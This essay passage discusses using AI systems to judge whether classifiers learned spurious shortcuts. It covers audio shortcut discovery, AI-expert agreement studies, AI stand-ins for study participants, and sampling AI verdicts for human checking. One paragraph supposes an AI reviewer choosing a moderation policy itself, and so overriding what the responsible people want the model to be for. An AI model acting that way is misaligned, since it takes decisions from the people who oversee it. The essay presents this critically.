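*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) describes an audio system that does not make the judgement itself. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize five kinds of sound. In one version of the training data, each target sound always came with another. For example, every clip of applause also contained laughter.

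The software silences short pieces of a recording to test how much each one affects the classifier's answer, then keeps the 10% with the most effect. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then picks out the concepts that recur across 30 clips, and the system keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

The researchers tested the classifiers on clips without the second sound to find out which had learned a shortcut. Average recall, the share of sounds each classifier identified correctly, fell significantly in four of the five cases. The largest fall was for liquids, from 85% to 58%, when there was no female speech.

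| Target sound | Sound that came with it | Shortcut learned? | What the system reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | No | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The system clearly named three of the four shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify it. One of the six models did recognize the wind, but the vote removed its answer. Voting helps filter out sounds that a single model invents, but it also removes correct answers that only one model gives.

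Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the system never listed one of the five accompanying sounds when the classifier had not learned to use it. But it did list "beep" and "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The explosion was probably a misidentified burst of clapping, and the beep may have been music cut short. Because the system lists core and spurious concepts together, a person has to decide that laughter is a bad reason to answer "applause" and clapping is a good one.

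### Do AI and human verdicts agree?

The best test would give AI systems and domain experts the same learned patterns and ask which are spurious. No available comparison does exactly this. The closest is in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where the large language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three psychologists judged whether each of the same 723 neural features was valid, not whether it was spurious. The psychologists worked separately first, then discussed their disagreements.

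| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI accepted | 103 | 183 |
| AI rejected | 35 | 402 |

The AI accepted 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists had rejected 64% of the features it accepted. Cohen's kappa for these numbers is only about 0.31. If the psychologists had reviewed only the features the AI accepted, they would have reviewed 286 instead of 723 but missed a quarter of the valid ones. In the final procedure, a psychologist checks the AI's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

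Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. In *RouterInterp* (2026), an AI system and two people labelled 150 examples to test descriptions of what parts of a language model respond to. The AI agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. *InsightPro* (2026) compared scores for 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of three experts, while the experts' correlation with one another was 0.57. A smaller model's correlation with the experts was 0.43, so stronger models seem to agree with experts more. But agreement was lowest for everyone on whether an idea was sound, which is perhaps the question most like the one a reviewer of learned patterns has to answer.

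Good average agreement can also hide a systematic mistake. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a vision-language model matched human annotators on four of five experiments with generated images. In the fifth, the annotators no longer recognized a baseball bat in 114 stick-like objects, but the model still identified a clear bat in 53 of them. The model may itself have relied on the general shape or the surrounding scene, which is the kind of fault that reviewers look for.

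### Stand-ins for human participants

Researchers could also use AI systems to test displays before showing them to people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) replaced the participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies with 14 AI models. They measured how closely each model's ranking of different kinds of explanation matched the ranking from people. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

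A model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong. For two displays i and j, let μ be the average human result and ε the model's error. The order is certain to stay the same if:

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

Suppose people score 70% with one display and 60% with another, and the AI scores 85% and 78%. The AI's errors of 15 and 18 points differ by only 3 points, so the first display still scores higher. If people had scored 70% and 69%, the same errors would have reversed the order.

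In the most relevant of the five original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three displays to improve a model by correcting its training data. The AI models' average correlation with the human ranking of the displays was 0.57, but a random order of three displays has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 or higher. The correlation was clearly above zero for only five of the 14 AI models. Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.5, although it was among the best on two of the other studies. Kenny and colleagues expect such tests to complement studies with people, not replace them.

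An AI system that perfectly imitated people's judgements would not necessarily be a good reviewer, because it would also make their mistakes, including missing a hospital tag when nobody has mentioned it. A system that always found the tag would be a better reviewer, but it would imitate people less accurately.

### Whose idea of the task?

Reviewers need knowledge from outside the data to tell which pattern is spurious, because the same data can fit two tasks. This is the main argument for having a person make the judgement, but it doesn't rule out an AI system. People also have to learn the task from somewhere, and a capable AI system can read the same task description.

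People are also easy to outperform in some respects. In one test, 41% of participants failed to notice that a model used colour. An AI system can examine every pattern instead of a short list, and run the same test on thousands of pictures without getting tired. A current model could probably also explain why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia, since that case is now well known.

Local facts are harder for an AI system to know. To explain the pale ring in the eye, Google's panel needed someone who knew how the screening programme referred its patients. An AI system might work this out, but only if it had the programme's records. Better access to information could remove this practical limit.

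Shared mistakes are a more lasting concern. AI reviewers learn from much of the same text and images as the models they review, so both may treat the same stereotype as normal. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used models from two companies, but both models worked from the same definition of "spurious", and neither kept the insult rule off the final list.

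Some disagreements are about what the model should do rather than about facts. A website, for example, has to choose between missing abuse and deleting harmless comments. An AI system can describe the consequences of each choice and apply a policy once someone has set it. If it chose the policy itself, it would be deciding what the model is for, and the people responsible for the model might want something different.

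The people who set the task could write down what they want in advance, but the insult example shows how easily a reasonable definition goes wrong. The fault in the phrase "not logically necessary" became obvious only in the list of rules it produced. The people who write the instructions therefore need to read some of the verdicts too, and with ten rules they can read them all.

A person checking an AI system's judgements on thousands of patterns would have to take a sample. Suppose the system accepts 10,000 patterns and the person checks 300 of them at random. At 45 seconds each, this takes just under four hours. If 1% of the accepted patterns were spurious, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore suggest that fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 are spurious, assuming the person can recognize a spurious pattern. It would not show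 which ones are spurious, and a single overlooked pattern could still matter a great deal if the model relies on it heavily.
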